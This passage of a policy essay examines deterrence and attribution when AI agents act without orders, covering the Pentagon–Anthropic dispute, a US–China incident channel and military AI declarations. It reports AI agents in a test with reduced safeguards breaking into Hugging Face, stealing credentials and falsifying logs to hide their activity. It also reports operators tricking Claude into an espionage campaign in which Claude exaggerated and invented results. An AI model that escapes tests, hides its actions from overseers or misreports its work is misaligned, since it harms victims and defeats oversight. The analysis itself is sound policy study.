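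The Pentagon's best argument is that a private company should not be able to veto a lawful operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the appeals court accepted evidence of two earlier problems. Researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it would not answer, and Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. Officials feared that soldiers could die if a model refused to help during a battle.

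Anthropic's best argument is that "all lawful purposes" restricts the military only as much as the law does, and American law does not ban fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's case also had weaknesses. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery, and kept using that version after the designation. The law firm advises contractors whom the ruling could hurt, so it has some interest in criticising the ruling.

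Anthropic also has a financial stake. It says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, an estimate no court has confirmed, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argues that the full court will probably rehear the case because it has reversed similar rulings in the government's favor three times since 2018.

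The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is mixed evidence about American oversight. The Pentagon removed Anthropic as a supplier after it insisted on a limit, which may discourage other suppliers from asking for one. But Anthropic could sue its own government, win one case and argue the other in public, which would be very difficult for a Chinese company. The dispute does not show that the Pentagon planned to use weapons without human control, though a planner in Beijing might suspect that it did.

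### American agents in other companies' systems

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, OpenAI was testing several of its most capable models, with reduced safeguards, in an environment it believed was isolated. The models obtained passwords or similar credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and reached Hugging Face's working systems. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports, citing Reuters, that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

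According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place on 11–13 July, but the company did not discover that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made the intrusion public. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, Beijing might have had to decide how to respond before anyone in the United States could explain what had happened.

Other American laboratories had similar incidents. Meta said in August that its AI had hacked another company. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

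*Sovereign by necessity?* objects to news reports that the models had "gone rogue", because that description shifts blame from the people who reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. It argues that the models were following OpenAI's instruction to find complicated ways through a computer system. This is a good argument about responsibility, but nobody is reported to have told them to falsify logs, so better isolation may not solve the whole problem.

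Chinese models could cause the same trouble. Moonshot warns in its release notes that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions on its user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous. No comparable Chinese incident has become well known, which could mean that Chinese laboratories have had none or have not disclosed any.

### How loose oversight weakens a threat

Loose oversight creates four difficulties for deterrence. They apply to any country whose agents can act without orders, including the United States.

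#### Leaders may not control the system

A threat of retaliation from Washington can change the orders a country's leaders give, but it does not directly affect what an AI agent does without orders, for example in a badly isolated test. The threat can still help indirectly if leaders respond by tightening their control of laboratories and military units. They are less likely to do so if they do not know what those organisations are running.

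Weak control can also make a country more frightening. Schelling wrote of "the threat that leaves something to chance", in which a state deters others by creating a danger that it does not fully control. A government with poorly supervised military AI might make its enemies somewhat more cautious this way, but it would also risk a war that neither side wanted.

#### An accident can look like an order

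Investigators usually infer a government's intentions from the target, the tools and what the intruder took. The more often a country's AI agents break into systems by accident, the less investigators can infer about its government's intentions from an intrusion.

In this invented example, a rival's government orders ten intrusions a year of a certain type. Its agents also make some without orders. American investigators can trace an intrusion to the rival's AI, but they do not know whether anyone ordered it. Before they look at the details:

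**chance that it was ordered = ordered intrusions ÷ all intrusions**

If there is one unauthorised intrusion a year, the chance is 10 ÷ 11, or 91 per cent. If there are 30, it falls to 10 ÷ 40, or 25 per cent.

Investigators then find that the intruder copied military files. Suppose this happens in 60 per cent of ordered intrusions and 5 per cent of unauthorised ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives:

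**new odds = old odds × (60% ÷ 5%) = old odds × 12**

With 30 unauthorised intrusions, the prior odds that the government ordered this one are 10 to 30. Multiplying those odds by 12 gives 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent.

The rival's government may also learn to make its own intrusions look like the accidents. If only 20 per cent of its ordered intrusions then copy military files, finding such copying multiplies the odds of a government order by 4 instead of 12.

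| What investigators know | 1 unauthorised intrusion a year | 30 unauthorised intrusions a year |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's AI did it | 91% | 25% |
| It also copied military files | 99% | 80% |
| It copied military files, but the government imitates accidents | 98% | 57% |

If Washington retaliated only when it was at least 90 per cent sure, it would retaliate in every case in the middle column and in none in the last, even though the government gave the same number of orders in both.

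#### Deniability lowers the chance of punishment

Doubt about intent lowers *p*, the chance of punishment, in the deterrence inequality, **sG − pC < V**. Suppose an intrusion has a 70 per cent chance of success (*s*), and success is worth 40 to the rival (*G*). Punishment would do the rival 50 in harm (*C*), and restraint is worth 5 (*V*). If the chance of punishment is 80 per cent, ordering the intrusion is worth 28 − 40 = −12, which is less than 5, so the rival holds back. If a plausible claim of accident lowers that chance to 20 per cent, the intrusion is worth 28 − 10 = 18, which is more than 5, so the rival goes ahead.

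Long before AI, governments worked through criminal hackers and front companies so that they could deny responsibility. An AI agent may make denial easier, because a hacker can confess or defect, but it can also make denial harder if the company that hosts the model records every instruction.

#### Accepting errors can save time

Suppose an AI system proposes 60 targets, of which 5 per cent are wrong, and an officer needs two minutes to check each one. Checking them all takes two hours, while checking every tenth takes 12 minutes but leaves about three wrong targets on the list. A state that cares less about those errors can strike almost two hours sooner.

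This matters only if the defender needs those two hours, for example to move aircraft or intercept missiles. Errors can also slow the attacker, because it wastes weapons on the wrong targets and may bring another country into the war. The officials interviewed by Pruet and colleagues also feared that AI would leave less time for decisions and make war seem risk-free, a danger that is not limited to authoritarian states.

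### Two intrusions compared

The GTG-1002 espionage campaign and an intrusion into an Australian government portal both involved American AI, but they raise different problems of attribution.

| | GTG-1002 | The Australian portal |
|---|---|---|
| Became public | November 2025 | After the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 |
| Targets | About 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government | A government portal for data from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme |
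| Work done by AI | An estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work | An agent made the entry |
| Attribution | Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, with high confidence | Australia identified an OpenAI agent |
| Sign of a government order | People chose the targets and stole data | None public |
| Official response | Chinese officials denied involvement; a US congressional committee questioned Anthropic | Australia announced the breach |

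People clearly planned the attack in the GTG-1002 campaign. The operators built software to direct Claude and convinced it that it was doing defensive security testing. Claude then searched for weaknesses, broke into systems, collected passwords and sorted stolen data, while the operators stepped in at a few decision points. Dodge and Hochberg report about four successful intrusions and say that Claude made thousands of requests at the peak, often several a second. Those details come from the part of their article that Claude largely wrote, though that part cites Anthropic's report.

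Claude worked quickly, but the operators still had to check its work because it exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented results. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, this unreliability is still an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

An agent that had accidentally got out of a test environment would be unlikely to leave such signs of planning. The link to the Chinese state is harder to check, because it depends on evidence that Anthropic holds. Security researchers complained that the company had published few technical details. The conclusion also suits Anthropic, which favours strict controls on China. No American sanctions or criminal charges over the campaign are publicly known, so even a confident attribution may have led to little punishment.

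In the Australian case, tracing the agent to OpenAI did not show that any government was involved. Australia is a close American ally and had little reason to think Washington wanted to spy on Medicare. If a Chinese company's agent had entered the portal the same way, many Australians would probably have assumed espionage. That assumption could be sensible, since China has more reason to spy on Australia, but it would make a real accident very hard to explain.

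### Holding states responsible regardless of intent

One remedy is to hold each state responsible for harm caused by AI agents run from its territory, including those of private companies, whether or not its government intended the harm. International law does not generally go that far, because a state is usually responsible for a company's conduct only if the state directed or controlled the company.

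Space law offers a precedent. A 1972 convention requires a state that launches a satellite to pay for damage the satellite causes on the ground, even if nobody was at fault. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. The Soviet Union later paid Canada C$3 million, about half of what Canada had claimed.

Such a rule removes the advantage of deniability, but it can weaken assurance. If *a* is the chance that a state is punished for an accident although it ordered nothing, restraint is worth *V − aC*. The condition for deterrence becomes:

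**sG − (p − a)C < V**

Only the difference between *p* and *a* deters. The table uses the values from the deniability example, with *p* at 80 per cent.

| Oversight | *a* | sG − (p − a)C | V | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | 5% | 28 − 37.5 = −9.5 | 5 | Holds back |
| Loose | 70% | 28 − 5 = 23 | 5 | Orders the intrusion |

A government with loose oversight expects to be punished almost as often when it behaves well as when it behaves badly. But tightening that oversight enough to cut *a* from 70 to 5 per cent would reduce its expected penalties by 32.5. This incentive is the best argument for the rule, so the rule is more useful against a state that can supervise its agents than against one that can't.

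A state should probably pay compensation for an accident and face retaliation only for an attack its government ordered. The United States would have to accept the same rule. It might owe Australia compensation for the Medicare breach, and China would certainly demand the same treatment.

### Making intrusions less likely to succeed

Better defences work against both accidents and attacks, so the defender does not have to know anyone's intentions. Most intrusions still exploit basic failings. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites a March 2026 report by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which found that attacks by AI models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

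The Hugging Face attack makes both points less reassuring. The agents found a previously unknown flaw and falsified logs. Basic precautions would still stop many intruders, but defenders also need records that an intruder cannot alter, such as copies on a separate system.

Laboratories can reduce accidents without a treaty by isolating their tests properly. This would also make the remaining intrusions easier to interpret, which helps foreign investigators as well as the laboratory's own government. In the Bayesian example, cutting unauthorised intrusions from 30 a year to one raises the chance from 25 to 91 per cent that a given intrusion was ordered.

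### The US–China incident channel

On 25 September 2026, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a channel for AI incidents. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that they created a separate dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release.

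The United States and China have not explained how their communication channel for AI incidents will work. The announcement gave no starting date and did not say what counts as an incident or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

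Experts interviewed by VOA suggested several answers:

- Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks an agent's unauthorised entry into systems in either country is a likely trigger.
- Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.
- Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks. She thinks an incident that affected nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

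Triolo adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The United States and China each have part of such a system. A 2025 California law requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. China requires network operators to report serious cyber incidents within hours, though that rule is not specifically about AI. Neither rule would help if a company did not yet know what its agents had done, as happened to OpenAI in July.

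Reporting an intrusion as an accident helps only if the other side has some reason to believe the report. In the earlier example, Washington was 80 per cent sure that the rival's government had ordered an intrusion, which is odds of 4 to 1. Suppose that the rival is Beijing, and that it reports 80 per cent of accidents but also reports 20 per cent of the intrusions it orders as accidents. A report would then cut the odds to 1 to 1, and Washington's estimate would fall to 50 per cent. If Beijing reported 80 per cent of its ordered intrusions as accidents too, Washington's estimate would stay at 80 per cent. Handing over logs or shutting down the agents at once would make a report more believable.

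The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to notify each other immediately of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. But in February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The AI channel also does not cover incidents involving Russia, Iran or North Korea.

### Declarations on military AI

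Governments can also promise to keep people in charge. Most of these promises are voluntary, and the countries that matter most have often refused to join.

| Document | United States | China | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Wrote it | Did not join | Britain, Canada, the EU members, Japan, South Korea and Turkey joined |
| Blueprint from the second REAIM summit, 2024 | Supported it | Refused | About 60 countries supported it |
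| "Pathways to Action" from the REAIM summit of February 2026 | Refused | Refused | 35 of the 85 countries present signed |
| Shenzhen understanding on human control, November 2026 | Announced by Bessent | Xi called for human control of AI in general | None |

REAIM is a series of international summits on responsible AI in the military domain. In 2023, the American declaration was the more specific document. It asked governments to develop military AI with methods and records that their own defence staff could inspect, which would cover two of the five parts of oversight. It did not provide for foreign inspectors.

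Russia and North Korea have opposed international rules more openly. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution to hold more talks on autonomous weapons, and only Russia, North Korea and Belarus voted against it.

The Shenzhen understanding could matter more because it involves both leading AI powers, but its content is uncertain. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent first describes human involvement in "any military decisions" that use AI, then mentions only a "major military operation". The narrower version would leave out a single drone strike and probably most cyber intrusions. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi wanted AI always to remain under human control, but mentions no specific military promise. Washington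 had not yet published its own account of the meeting when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* appeared.

A government could promise publicly that a person approves every major military operation. Outsiders cannot verify this promise, so it does little to stop a government that intends to break it, but it could still help with attribution. If China and the United States both make this promise, neither can easily blame a large attack on a machine afterwards. The promise would not cover a company's agent that escapes from a test.
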